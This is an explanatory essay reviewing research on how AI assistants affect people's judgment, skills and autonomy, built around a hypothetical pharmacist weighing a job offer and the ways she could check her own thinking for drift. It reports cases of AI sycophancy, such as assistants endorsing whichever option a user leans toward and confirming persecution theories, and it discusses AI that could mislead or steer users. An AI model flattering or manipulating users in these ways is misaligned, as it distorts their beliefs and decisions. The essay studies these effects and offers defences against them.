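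A more recent experiment found no overconfidence. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) had 704 people predict how many of six questions they would get right on a final test. People who had worked without AI underestimated their scores by 0.93 questions, and people who had used an ordinary AI assistant underestimated theirs by 0.53, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiment also measured how well people's confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. People who had worked alone scored 0.75 and those who had used AI scored 0.70, but this difference could also be due to chance. Whether people overrate themselves after using AI may depend on how hard the task is and what researchers ask them to predict.

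There is less evidence about what happens over months. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) followed people through three rounds of problem-solving and reports that they used AI more over time, became less confident that they could check its answers, and increasingly overrated their performance on complex problems. But the problems also became more complex, which could explain part of the pattern.

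People's reports also depend on how researchers ask. The software engineering students in *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) filled in surveys after each phase of a project, and nearly all of them said that AI had helped their team reach its goals or save time. In focus groups, students also described giving up their judgment to the AI and feeling disconnected from their work, which had hardly come up in the surveys. Both accounts can be true, since a tool can save a student time while she stops thinking about what she is building.

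Feeling in control is no better a guide. For *Reactive Writers*, researchers interviewed 19 people right after they wrote with an opinionated assistant, and played their writing sessions back to them. The writers had felt fully in control because they could always edit the text, even though many of their ideas had begun as the assistant's suggestions. Ruth is also free to disagree with every reply, which may be why she doesn't ask herself whether she actually does.

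### Losing a skill

Researchers have to take the AI away to find out whether using it weakens a skill. Liu, Christian and colleagues did this in three randomised experiments of about 15 minutes each, reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026). In the largest, 585 people solved a few easy fraction problems alone, then worked on harder ones. For the harder problems, about half had a chatbot that had been given the solutions. The researchers then removed it without warning and gave everyone the same three final problems. People who had used the chatbot solved 71% of these, compared with 77% for people who had worked alone throughout.

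The gap was larger in a reading comprehension experiment with 168 people, where those who had lost the chatbot scored 76% and the comparison group scored 89%. Those who had lost the chatbot also skipped more questions, 8% against 1%. The gap was larger still in the first fractions experiment, at 57% against 74%. But the researchers had excluded people who solved very few practice problems, and weak participants with a chatbot could avoid exclusion by copying its answers. This probably exaggerated the difference, so Liu and colleagues corrected the procedure for the larger experiment.

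How people used the chatbot seems to matter. In the larger experiment, 61% of those who had it said they mainly used it to get answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems on their own. Those who asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about the same as people who never had a chatbot. But people chose how to use it, and those who ignored it did best, at 89%. Some of the gaps may therefore come from differences between the people themselves, even though the groups had done about equally well on the easy problems at the start.

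Liu and colleagues think that instant answers change how long people expect a problem to take, so working alone feels like more effort than it used to. They also think that people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they are capable of. Both explanations are plausible, but so are simpler ones. People who copied answers had less practice with fractions. Others may have been annoyed at losing the chatbot and stopped trying, since nobody paid them for correct answers. The tests came minutes after people lost the chatbot, so the experiments can't show whether the effect lasted until the next day.

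In *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch* (2025), André Barcaui randomly assigned undergraduates to study a subject with or without ChatGPT, then gave them a surprise test 45 days later. The students who had used ChatGPT scored 57.5%, and the others scored 68.5%.

The best-known evidence about experts is a study of doctors in Poland that Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025. Nineteen experienced endoscopists, who examine the bowel with a camera, began using an AI system that highlights possible growths on the screen. In the three months before the system arrived, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the patients they examined without AI.

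| Study | When people worked without AI | After using AI | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, fractions | Immediately | 71% | 77% |
| Liu and colleagues, reading | Immediately | 76% | 89% |
| Barcaui, coursework | 45 days later | 57.5% | 68.5% |
| Budzyń and colleagues, patients with an adenoma found | In the first three months, between uses | 22.4% | 28.4% |

In the first three rows, the comparison group is people whom the researchers randomly assigned to work without AI. In the last row, it is the same doctors earlier, with different patients. The doctors also examined many more patients after the system arrived, so they may have been more tired or hurried. Even when they used the AI, they found adenomas in only about 25% of patients, fewer than they had found before it arrived, which suggests that something besides a loss of skill had changed. Shaw and Nave cite the study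 as a sign that repeated deference can erode expertise. It may well be, but a six-point fall in an observational study is weak evidence.

Barcaui's trial is therefore the clearest of these examples of harm lasting weeks, and the harm was that students failed to gain knowledge. The doctors already had the skill, but they were still using AI with other patients, so it is unknown whether their performance would have recovered if they had stopped.

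Schools may show the same thing on a larger scale. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that students spent less time on maths problems once they had generative AI, and remembered less of what they studied. It argues that students using calculators and search engines still did the reasoning, so those tools did not have this effect. It treats the pattern as a sign of cognitive surrender across a population. But students who spend less time on a problem usually learn less from it, even if they judge every answer carefully, so the pattern is not direct evidence that they stopped judging the answers.

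Ruth's risk probably differs from skill to skill. She still practises pharmacy every day without the assistant, but she seldom has to weigh a major life decision, and this time she is doing all of the weighing in the app.

### When AI helps people learn

In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues had nearly a thousand Turkish high school students practise maths with an ordinary chatbot, a tutor built from the same model, or only their books. Students with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more of the practice problems than students without AI, but scored 17% lower in an exam taken without AI. They didn't think they had done any worse. The tutor gave hints that teachers had helped write, and avoided giving away answers. Students who used it did much better in practice than students without AI, and about as well in the exam.

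The tutor prevented most of the harm but did not make the students better at maths. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), by Greg Kestin and colleagues, reports a gain. In the study, 194 Harvard students took two physics lessons, one in a well-run class and the other at home with an AI tutor. They learned more than twice as much with the tutor, and in less time. The researchers tested them soon after each lesson and had designed the tutor carefully around the material, so the result does not show what happens when students use an ordinary assistant as they please.

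These results suggest that what a person asks an AI to do affects her learning more than whether she uses one. Ruth could ask the assistant to explain how to read a company's accounts and then read them herself. She might finish the month better able to judge small companies. If she asks only whether the accounts look healthy, she will probably learn nothing, although she may get a correct answer sooner.

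Better skills would help her judge the assistant's claims, but her values could still drift.

### Emotional reliance

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, published in early 2025 by Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI, reports a four-week trial in which 981 adults used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned people to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal matters, practical matters or anything they liked. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and signs of problematic use such as being unable to cut down.

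People who chose to use the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and to see less of other people. This was the strongest pattern in the trial, but the researchers hadn't assigned anyone to heavy use, so lonely people may have just talked to the chatbot more. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether using one for a month makes people lonelier or more dependent than they would otherwise have been.

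The conditions that the researchers did assign had smaller and more complicated effects. Voice users initially seemed less lonely and less dependent than text users, but this advantage shrank among heavy users, particularly those with the neutral voice. People who discussed personal matters became slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who could discuss anything. Among heavy users, practical conversations were associated with greater dependence. This is surprising, since someone who asks only about pensions and salaries might assume that she won't become attached.

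The trial did not test people's judgment. Dependent people might assess the chatbot's advice as well as anyone else. Or they might avoid questioning it because arguing would make its company less pleasant, or return more often and so be exposed to any influence for longer. Frequent return is the more worrying possibility because people in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues wanted to return to an AI that took their side. But no single study has yet shown every step from attachment to worse judgment.

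### Signs of lost judgment in real conversations

Volunteers in a trial may behave differently from people talking to an AI about their own lives. In January 2026, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere published *Who's in Charge?*, which analyzed about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude models from one week in December 2025. They looked for signs that a conversation could make someone's view of reality less accurate, give them value judgments that were not really their own, or lead them to act against their own values.

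An AI model first filtered out conversations where distortion was unlikely, such as routine technical help. Claude then rated each kind of distortion in the rest from none to severe, and the researchers compared a sample of its ratings with human ones. A conversation might be rated severe if Claude confirmed a user's elaborate theory of persecution, declared the user's partner toxic, or wrote a complete message to the partner that the user seemed ready to send unchanged. The researchers also recorded circumstances that could make distortion more likely, such as the user treating Claude as an authority, being attached to it, or going through a crisis.

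| Kind of distortion | Conversations with severe potential |
|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | About 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | About 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases were much more common, at roughly 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations. Severe cases still matter for a product with so many users, since a million conversations would include nearly 800 with severe potential to distort someone's beliefs.

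In a separate set of conversations rated with a thumbs up or down, users approved more often of those with moderate or severe potential for distortion than of others. But they rated conversations worse than average when the transcript contained signs that they had already acted on Claude's value judgments or sent a message it had written, and some said they wished they had trusted their own instincts. People who seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it still rated the conversations highly, perhaps because a false belief is harder to notice than a damaged friendship.

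The researchers measured the potential for harm, because a transcript cannot show what someone believed afterwards. Ruth might tell the assistant that it is right and she will resign tomorrow, then change her mind overnight, or she might disagree with it and come round to its view a week later. The study is also better suited to finding a dramatic conversation than gradual drift, because Claude rated each conversation separately. Thirty evenings of mild influence would appear as thirty mild cases, even if their combined effect was large.

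Among the conversations that users rated, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell whether this happened because the models, the users or the subjects they discussed had changed, or because different people had started leaving ratings.

### When people start to think alike

A society can also lose diversity of expression and thought when many people rely on the same few models, even if none of them is harmed individually. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026), in *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, argue that language models are making people's writing, opinions and reasoning more similar. They describe a loop in which models favour the most common patterns in their training text, people absorb those patterns, and developers train new models on what those people write.

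The evidence is strongest for writing. When models polish people's posts, essays and articles, the texts become more alike in complexity, and it becomes harder to guess the writer's age, personality or politics from them. This can protect privacy and reduce prejudice against people who write in non-standard ways, but it can also erase useful information, such as the repetition and missing words that may be early signs of Alzheimer's disease.

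In experiments that Sourati and colleagues review, people who used ChatGPT to brainstorm came up with more ideas, in more detail, but their ideas were more alike. Less creative writers benefited most. Each person could truthfully say that the AI had helped, but couldn't have discovered the loss of variety by looking only at their own work.

Consulting the same AI could make a group less accurate even if it makes each member more accurate. Suppose 100 pharmacists each estimate next year's demand for a drug, and each is typically off by 10 boxes, some too high and some too low. Their errors mostly cancel, so the average of their estimates is typically off by only 1 box (10 divided by the square root of 100). Then they all start consulting the same AI. Each pharmacist's own error falls to 4 boxes, but they now also share the AI's error, which is typically another 4. Each is now typically off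 by about 5.7 boxes (the square root of 4² + 4²) instead of 10. But the shared error doesn't cancel, so the average is now typically off by about 4 boxes instead of 1.

These pharmacists may all have kept their autonomy, if each checked the AI's record, found it good, and sensibly adjusted their estimates. A person can also lose autonomy without becoming more like anyone else. Bob's belief in Nova, for example, made him less like his friends. Concern about Ruth's autonomy is therefore about how she came to her view of the job, while concern about convergence is about whether thousands of other pharmacists reached the same view from the same source.

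The article by Sourati and colleagues is an opinion piece, not a systematic review, and much of its evidence concerns text that models wrote or edited. That text could become more uniform even if people's thinking stayed as varied as before. Sourati and colleagues say that researchers still lack long-term studies to show how sustained AI use changes people's reasoning and whether any changes are reversible.

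## Ways to check one's own thinking for drift

Until such long-term studies exist, Ruth has to find out for herself whether the month has changed how she thinks, using the same mind that may have changed. It therefore makes sense to begin with the checks that rely least on her present judgment. A number she wrote down before the first evening stays the same even if her standards change, and a friend who never used the assistant has her own standards. But if Ruth writes down her answer each evening before asking the assistant, she is relying entirely on her judgment that day.

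### A dated baseline

The students in Wolfe and Williams's experiments remembered only about a quarter of the change in their opinions, so Ruth should not trust her memory of what she used to think. Before the first evening, she could write down the date, her estimate of the company's chance of lasting three years, and the least she would need to see before resigning. She should keep this record where the assistant can't summarise it for her, ideally on paper, because many people in the choice-blindness experiments accepted an altered record of their own views.

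In *Cautions about LLMs in Human Cognitive Loops*, Alice Blair suggests that before talking to an AI that could mislead them, people also write down the ways the conversation might reasonably change their minds. If their views change in some other way, they go over their reasoning with extra care. Ruth might write that a higher salary or a big new customer would make her keener on the job. If by the end of the month she is keener because the hospital never appreciated her, she has a reason to recheck her reasoning. Blair points out that an AI could still steer people's views within the range they had allowed, and that a capable enough system could talk them out of their commitment. The evidence for written baselines comes from experiments on memory, and nobody appears to have tested Blair's version.

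The baseline should also record what Ruth doesn't know, because AI advice makes people less willing to admit ignorance. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, paying people for accuracy made them ask for the AI's advice less often and override it more, but did not fully restore that willingness. If Ruth writes "I don't know" beside the company's prospects on the first evening and gives a confident answer on the thirtieth, she will notice the change and can ask what she has learned since.

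A baseline can include a date for deciding whether to stop using AI. Blair expected to be able to use language models safely for another couple of months, and to become uneasy once they reached roughly the level of GPT-5. A commenter asked Blair to reconsider after those couple of months, warning that someone affected gradually may think everything is fine until it is too late. Blair did so, decided that models were still too stupid for meaningful deception, and set a reminder to check again in three months. A reminder prompts the review, but the reviewer has been using AI the whole time. Another commenter questioned leaving the decision to a later Blair who might already have been exposed to stronger models.

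### A self-test with numbers

Ruth could also rate a set of statements from 0 to 10 before and after the month. The statements should be concrete, such as "I would not join a company without seeing its accounts". She might give a vaguer one, such as "I need good evidence before a big decision", a 9 both times even if her standard for good evidence had dropped.

Her ratings will differ a little even if her views have not changed. Suppose the differences have a standard deviation of 1.5, so about two-thirds of them fall within 1.5 points of their average. A single rating would then have to move by about 3 points to stand out, and in a list of 20 statements, at least one would probably move that much by chance.

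An average is more reliable because many random differences cancel. Its standard error, the typical size of the chance error that remains, is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of statements. For 20 statements that is 1.5 / √20, or 0.34. By the usual 5% threshold, an average change counts as real only if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, or 0.66 points here. If Ruth's ratings moved by 0.5 on average, she couldn't tell that from noise.

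She would need (1.96 × 1.5 / 0.5)², or 35, statements for an average of 0.5 to reach the threshold. But if her true drift is 0.5, her measured average will fall below 0.5 about half the time, and she will miss the drift. For an 80% chance of detecting it, the usual formula adds 0.84 to the 1.96, so she would need (2.80 × 1.5 / 0.5)², or 71, statements.

| Number of statements | Standard error | Smallest average change that passes | Chance of detecting a drift of 0.5 |
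|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 32% |
| 35 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 71 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 80% |

The standard deviation here is invented. Ruth could measure her own by rating the same statements twice, a few days apart, before she starts using the assistant.

The calculation assumes that the random errors in the ratings are independent. If Ruth sleeps badly before the second test, she may rate everything lower, and adding more statements won't average that out. A correlation of only 0.1 between the errors in any two ratings would raise the standard error for 71 statements from 0.18 to 0.50, and a drift of 0.5 would again be too small to distinguish from random error.

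It also assumes that the views drift in the same direction. Ruth has to score the statements so that a higher number always means the same thing, such as being readier to leave. If her score for salary rose by a point and her score for security fell by a point, the average change would be zero even though both views had changed.

Even a clear result would not show that the AI was responsible, since Ruth also had two bad weeks on the ward and quarrelled with her sister. She therefore needs a second set of statements, scored in a similar way, on subjects she never discusses with the AI. For example, she could rate how willing she is to lend money to a friend or travel without booking a hotel. If she has become more willing to take risks there too, something other than the conversations may have changed her. Comparing the two sets also removes some of the error caused by things like a bad night,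 which should affect both.

This comparison needs more statements because both averages contain noise. With 71 in each set, the standard error of the difference is 1.5 × √(2/71), or 0.25, so Ruth's chance of detecting a drift of 0.5 falls to about 50%. To restore it to 80%, she would need 142 in each set, and few people would rate 284 statements twice. Detecting a drift of a full point would take only 36 in each. The self-test is therefore practical for large changes on a subject she has thought of in advance, but it will usually miss small ones.

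### People who have not had the same conversations

A friend can spot a change that Ruth would not have thought to list. *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* advises people who have developed an idea with an AI to go "cold turkey" by writing the idea out without any help, cutting it to a few sentences, and seeing how other people react. If Ruth explained her decision to her sister this way, her sister might ask whether she had spoken to anyone who used to work there, which Ruth had meant to do four weeks earlier.

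Most of the evidence for this check comes from cases like Bob's, in which other people noticed something was wrong long before the person did. But Bob's change was dramatic, and friends may be much worse at noticing that someone has become slightly easier to convince.

*I can't tell if my ideas are good anymore*, a forum thread from July 2025, shows another difficulty. Its writer complained that talking to "robots" had made all their ideas seem amazing, and told readers to talk to real people instead. A commenter replied that real people are less positive than AI but also give bad feedback, attacking many good ideas and supporting many bad ones, so one eventually has to try things out. The writer answered that this had opened their mind, but later came back embarrassed that they had given up their main point after one reasonable objection and had asked an AI how to reply without looking dumb.

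The commenter is right that being human doesn't make someone a reliable judge. Ruth's sister may dislike any change, or know nothing about software companies. Her advantage is that her mistakes probably have different causes from the assistant's. That advantage shrinks if she has been asking the same assistant about Ruth's job. Blair thinks someone determined to escape AI's influence altogether would also have to avoid people who talk to language models.

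Ruth can weaken the check by choosing a sympathetic friend or leaving out the awkward parts. A better check would be to give someone her reasons from the first evening and the thirtieth, without dates, and ask which set came from a person who had looked into the company more carefully. That person would then judge Ruth's reasoning instead of her account of it.

Someone who checks her thinking by talking to another person may not enjoy it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), people discussed a decision with a chatbot or another participant and preferred the chatbot's advice. Neither kind of advice changed what people did when real money was at stake, so the preference is weak evidence of which adviser was more useful.

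### A fresh conversation or another model

A second AI is quicker to consult than a sister, and it has not spent a month adapting to Ruth. In *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real*, the forum user eggsyntax (2025) advises people who think they have made a discovery with an AI's help to ask a model they have never discussed it with. They should preferably use a new account, or at least turn off memory and personalisation. They should not say that the idea is theirs, and should decide how much weight to give the answer before reading it.

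If the new model is critical, eggsyntax expects people to be strongly tempted to show its answer to the first one, but advises against it, because a model that has misled them once will probably do so again by explaining the criticism away. The new model may also become unreliable in a long discussion, once the user's messages reveal what they want.

An experiment with medical cases supports the advice to keep one's own view hidden. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, gave 61 difficult cases to 8 language models in 21 configurations. Each model first suggested diagnoses on its own, then saw an expert's reasoning and was told to do its own analysis anyway. The share of runs in which the model and the expert had at least three diagnoses in common rose from 65.8% to 93.5%.

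Some of that was useful, because the expert's list included the right diagnosis. When the researchers supplied reasoning that left it out, the models became less likely to include it, by 5.4 percentage points on average and by nearly 30 for GPT-4o. Several models that reasoned at length before answering showed little or no drop. A doctor reading the second answer could easily mistake the overlap for independent confirmation. Similarly, if Ruth gives a new model her five reasons for leaving and asks for an opinion, its answer may repeat three of them as if they were independent conclusions.

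Asking a model the same question several times can help. Lopez and colleagues ran each case 20 times and looked at harmful next steps that the misleading reasoning had introduced. On average, the models repeated 41% of the severely harmful ones, but only 9.7% appeared in more than half of a model's runs. Ruth could ask her question in five fresh conversations and take seriously only the points that recur. This would filter out chance mistakes, but not a tendency that affects every run.

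Using models from different companies has the same limit. Blair recommends doing this and paying close attention to where the models disagree, but warns that they might all mislead in the same way, or that the user might believe the most persuasive one. If training on human approval has made two assistants inclined to agree with the user, their agreement with each other is weaker evidence than it seems.

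AI second opinions have some value on factual questions. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which doctors made better diagnoses with AI than with conventional resources, whether they consulted it first or used it as a second opinion. A medical case has a right diagnosis, so it is possible to check whether the second opinion helped, but there is no comparable answer to how much Ruth should care about security.

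### The same question with the opposite slant

Ruth can find out how much an assistant follows her lead by suggesting one option, then a competing one, and seeing whether it agrees with both. The forum thread's writer later gave an example in a longer account with the same title, *I Can't Tell If My Ideas Are Good Anymore*, on a personal website. The writer suggested building part of a program as a separate small service, and Claude called this thoughtful. The writer then suggested a simple database instead, and Claude called that a much better approach.

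A commenter in the original thread compared this kind of bias to the problem of getting fair results from a coin that may be weighted. The solution is to toss the coin twice and count the result only if it is heads then tails or tails then heads, since these are equally likely however biased the coin is. The commenter thought that people can similarly get useful feedback from a biased AI if they are careful about how they ask.

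Suppose Ruth opens two fresh conversations, and says in one that she is inclined to leave the hospital and in the other that she is inclined to stay. The assistant usually agrees with her. To use invented numbers, if leaving is the better choice, it recommends leaving 90% of the time when she leans toward leaving and 20% of the time when she leans toward staying. If staying is better, it recommends leaving 80% and 10% of the time, respectively.

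| What the two replies recommend | Probability if leaving is better | Probability if staying is better |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever she said she was inclined to do | 72% | 72% |
| Leaving, both times | 18% | 8% |
| Staying, both times | 8% | 18% |
| The opposite of her inclination, both times | 2% | 2% |

If she starts with even odds and asks only once, leaning towards leaving, a recommendation to leave raises the probability that leaving is better to 53%. If she also asks while leaning towards staying, and both replies recommend leaving, it rises to 69%. Most of the time each reply will agree with the leaning she stated, so she will learn nothing about the job, but she will learn that a month of agreement was weak evidence.

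This check tests the assistant, so Ruth still has to work out for herself how its agreeableness has affected her. It misses any bias that doesn't depend on her slant, such as a habit of praising bold decisions. She also has to argue sincerely for staying at the hospital, and if she has drifted a long way, her case may be so weak that the assistant has good reason to reject it.

### Time away from AI

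davidad has taken two week-long breaks from language models, one at the end of 2024 and another in the spring of 2025. He also talked to people during the first break, to help him decide whether to go further into his work with models. Both times he went back to them. A break like this could show Ruth whether her enthusiasm for the job lasts without nightly encouragement, and whether she can still set out the arguments alone. If she can't get through the week, she has learned something about her dependence.

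Ruth would still be the one judging, and a week may not be long enough to undo much. Teng and colleagues found that a chatbot's effect on people's moral judgments lasted at least two weeks, and davidad himself doubts that a person can act as though a model had never shaped them. The first day or two could also mislead her. People in the experiments by Liu and colleagues did worse immediately after losing access to a chatbot, so she might decide that she needs the assistant when she only needs some practice. No known experiment has tested whether a break helps people recognise drift. Ruth would get more from a break if she repeated her ratings before and after it.

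Some people recommend breaks mainly to stop the drift, rather than to test for it. In the forum thread, one commenter suggested custom instructions that tell the AI to be sceptical. Another thought that someone in the writer's position should get some distance from language models instead of adjusting the settings. This commenter said the forum's moderators hear from about 20 people a day who describe discovering important patterns with an AI, and that most of it makes little sense.

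A commenter under Blair's post went further and proposed never talking to language models. The commenter offered no argument for this, and only wanted people to remember that not using AI at all is an option. Blair thought the benefits still outweighed the danger, at least for now, but called this a bet that might turn out badly.

### Answering before asking

By far the most thoroughly tested check is making people think before they accept an AI's answer, often by having them commit to their own answer first. Such methods are called cognitive forcing functions. They come from fields such as medicine, where a doctor might have to rule out an alternative before settling on a diagnosis.

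In the best-known experiment, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace whichever ingredient had the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly three-quarters of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion.

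| Which ingredient people chose when the AI was wrong | Suggestion shown immediately | With cognitive forcing | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's wrong choice | 64% | 48% | – |
| The right ingredient | 8% | 27% | 49% |

Forcing people to think helped on the meals where the AI was wrong, but people who never saw its mistakes still did far better on those meals. Forcing did not improve accuracy overall, as people chose the right ingredient 57% of the time with it and 56% without it. The experiment did not detect a difference between answering first and the other two methods.

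Although forcing helped, the systems that used it took more effort, and people found them more complex and less satisfying. The people who liked and trusted a system most tended to do worst when it was wrong, though this is only a correlation. Forcing helped people who enjoy hard thinking more than it helped others. They got better at choosing both the right ingredient and the best replacement for it, while others clearly improved only at choosing the ingredient.

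Professionals who answer before seeing an AI's assessment can end up ignoring good advice. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Some saw an AI's assessment from the start, and the others saw it only after recording their own. When the AI flagged a finding, those who saw its assessment from the start agreed with it 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who answered first. Answering first made the radiologists less likely to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong. It didn't take noticeably longer, but those who did it found the AI less useful.

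Those who had answered first revised only 70 of 10,560 answers, or about 5% of those on which the AI had disagreed with them. Writing down her answer first is therefore much more useful to Ruth on her first evening with the assistant than after a month, when her judgment may already have changed. If it has, the check will preserve the changed judgment and may make her less open to a reply that would have corrected it.

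Newer studies suggest that timing and the choice of question matter. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), people with enough time who used AI wrote the best essays when they worked alone first and used it late. They also showed less myside bias, the tendency to favour arguments for one's own side, than people who had no AI. Under time pressure, those who had AI from the start did best. Ruth has a month, so she has time to begin alone.

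Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review an AI's plan for a piece of writing before they saw the draft. Asking them to identify the plan's hidden assumptions reduced overreliance most, without making the task feel harder. Asking how the result would change if one step were different worked less well, and combining the two questions may have done harm. But people thought the less effective question was more helpful, so Ruth can't choose a check by how useful it feels. It might help her to ask what the assistant's advice assumes, such as that the hospital would have her back.

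### An unfamiliar style as one check among these

Ruth could also occasionally change the assistant's manner and see whether its advice still appeals to her. For example, she could have its best paragraph in favour of leaving rewritten in the voice of the stage oracle. If the argument then sounds empty, some of its force may have come from its polite, balanced prose. But an oracle can also make a good argument sound silly, and she has to decide which has happened. This check therefore relies on her present judgment almost as much as answering first does, and it lacks the experimental support that answering first has.

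A commenter on Blair's post similarly proposed reading a powerful model's output only after a smaller model had rephrased it. Blair liked the idea but noted that if the rephrasing keeps the meaning, it also keeps any harmful ideas, and if it doesn't, the user loses information. A month of one-sided advice could become less charming when reworded but stay just as one-sided.

The writer of the forum thread used a theatrical voice for another purpose, to stop GPT-4o from amplifying whatever mood they brought to it. They had it talk like Kim Kitsuragi, a composed detective in the video game *Disco Elysium* who refuses to indulge his partner. By the writer's count, a model stayed critical for three or four exchanges when asked politely for criticism, and for eight to twelve when playing a sceptical character. The writer ran no controlled comparison, and made these counts when they no longer trusted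 their own judgment of AI feedback.

If the count is right, a character can make an AI less agreeable for a while, but that doesn't necessarily help its user notice drift, and an AI that disagrees more doesn't necessarily have better judgment. *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* argues that asking a model to be "brutally honest" is little use, because a critic that attacks everything is no better at recognising a good idea than one that praises everything. A month later, the writer was using a character that called their code "enterprise ceremony bullshit" and had them rewrite all of it. Someone in that position may still be deferring to the AI, even though it is now rude instead of flattering.

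### When a check finds nothing

A person who passes a check may relax more than the result justifies. *kbear's shortform* recommends "recreational llm psychosis" as a kind of inoculation. A person discusses a slightly cranky theory of physics with a chatbot, setting a message limit beforehand if necessary, to see what being carried away feels like. kbear is not too worried about getting trapped, partly because they know what to expect. The exercise may well teach people to recognise that feeling, but a month of a chatbot mildly agreeing with them about their job may not produce it. Someone who has practised on the dramatic kind of drift could then take the feeling's absence as a good sign.

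Passing several checks helps less if they share a weakness. Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 50% chance that her thinking has drifted, and each of three checks would miss the drift half the time. If the misses are independent, all three would miss it one time in eight, and passing them all would lower the probability of drift to 11%. But if all three depend on her present standards, and so succeed or fail together, passing them all lowers it only to 33%, the same as passing one. She would do better to combine a written baseline with a review by her sister than to question herself in three different ways.

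Ruth can also measure how much a check misses by asking an AI for deliberately deceptive arguments, as Blair did with OpenAI's o3-mini-high on machine learning. The model's attempts failed in areas Blair knew very well, but in a less familiar part of the field, Blair couldn't find the flaw even after a hint about which step contained it. Ruth would probably find the same difference between drug interactions and company accounts.

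She should also decide in advance what she will do if a check goes badly, as eggsyntax advises doing before asking a second model for its verdict. On the first evening, she could write down that she will not resign until she has seen the accounts, however good her reasons for skipping them seem later.

Since any of these checks can miss something, Blair also recommends preferring actions that are easy to undo, and being more suspicious of an AI's advice to buy a house than of its advice to go for a walk. Blair adds that this preference can keep people from acting when the best choice is irreversible. Ruth could ask the hospital for three months of unpaid leave and try the new job before resigning, though the hospital might refuse.
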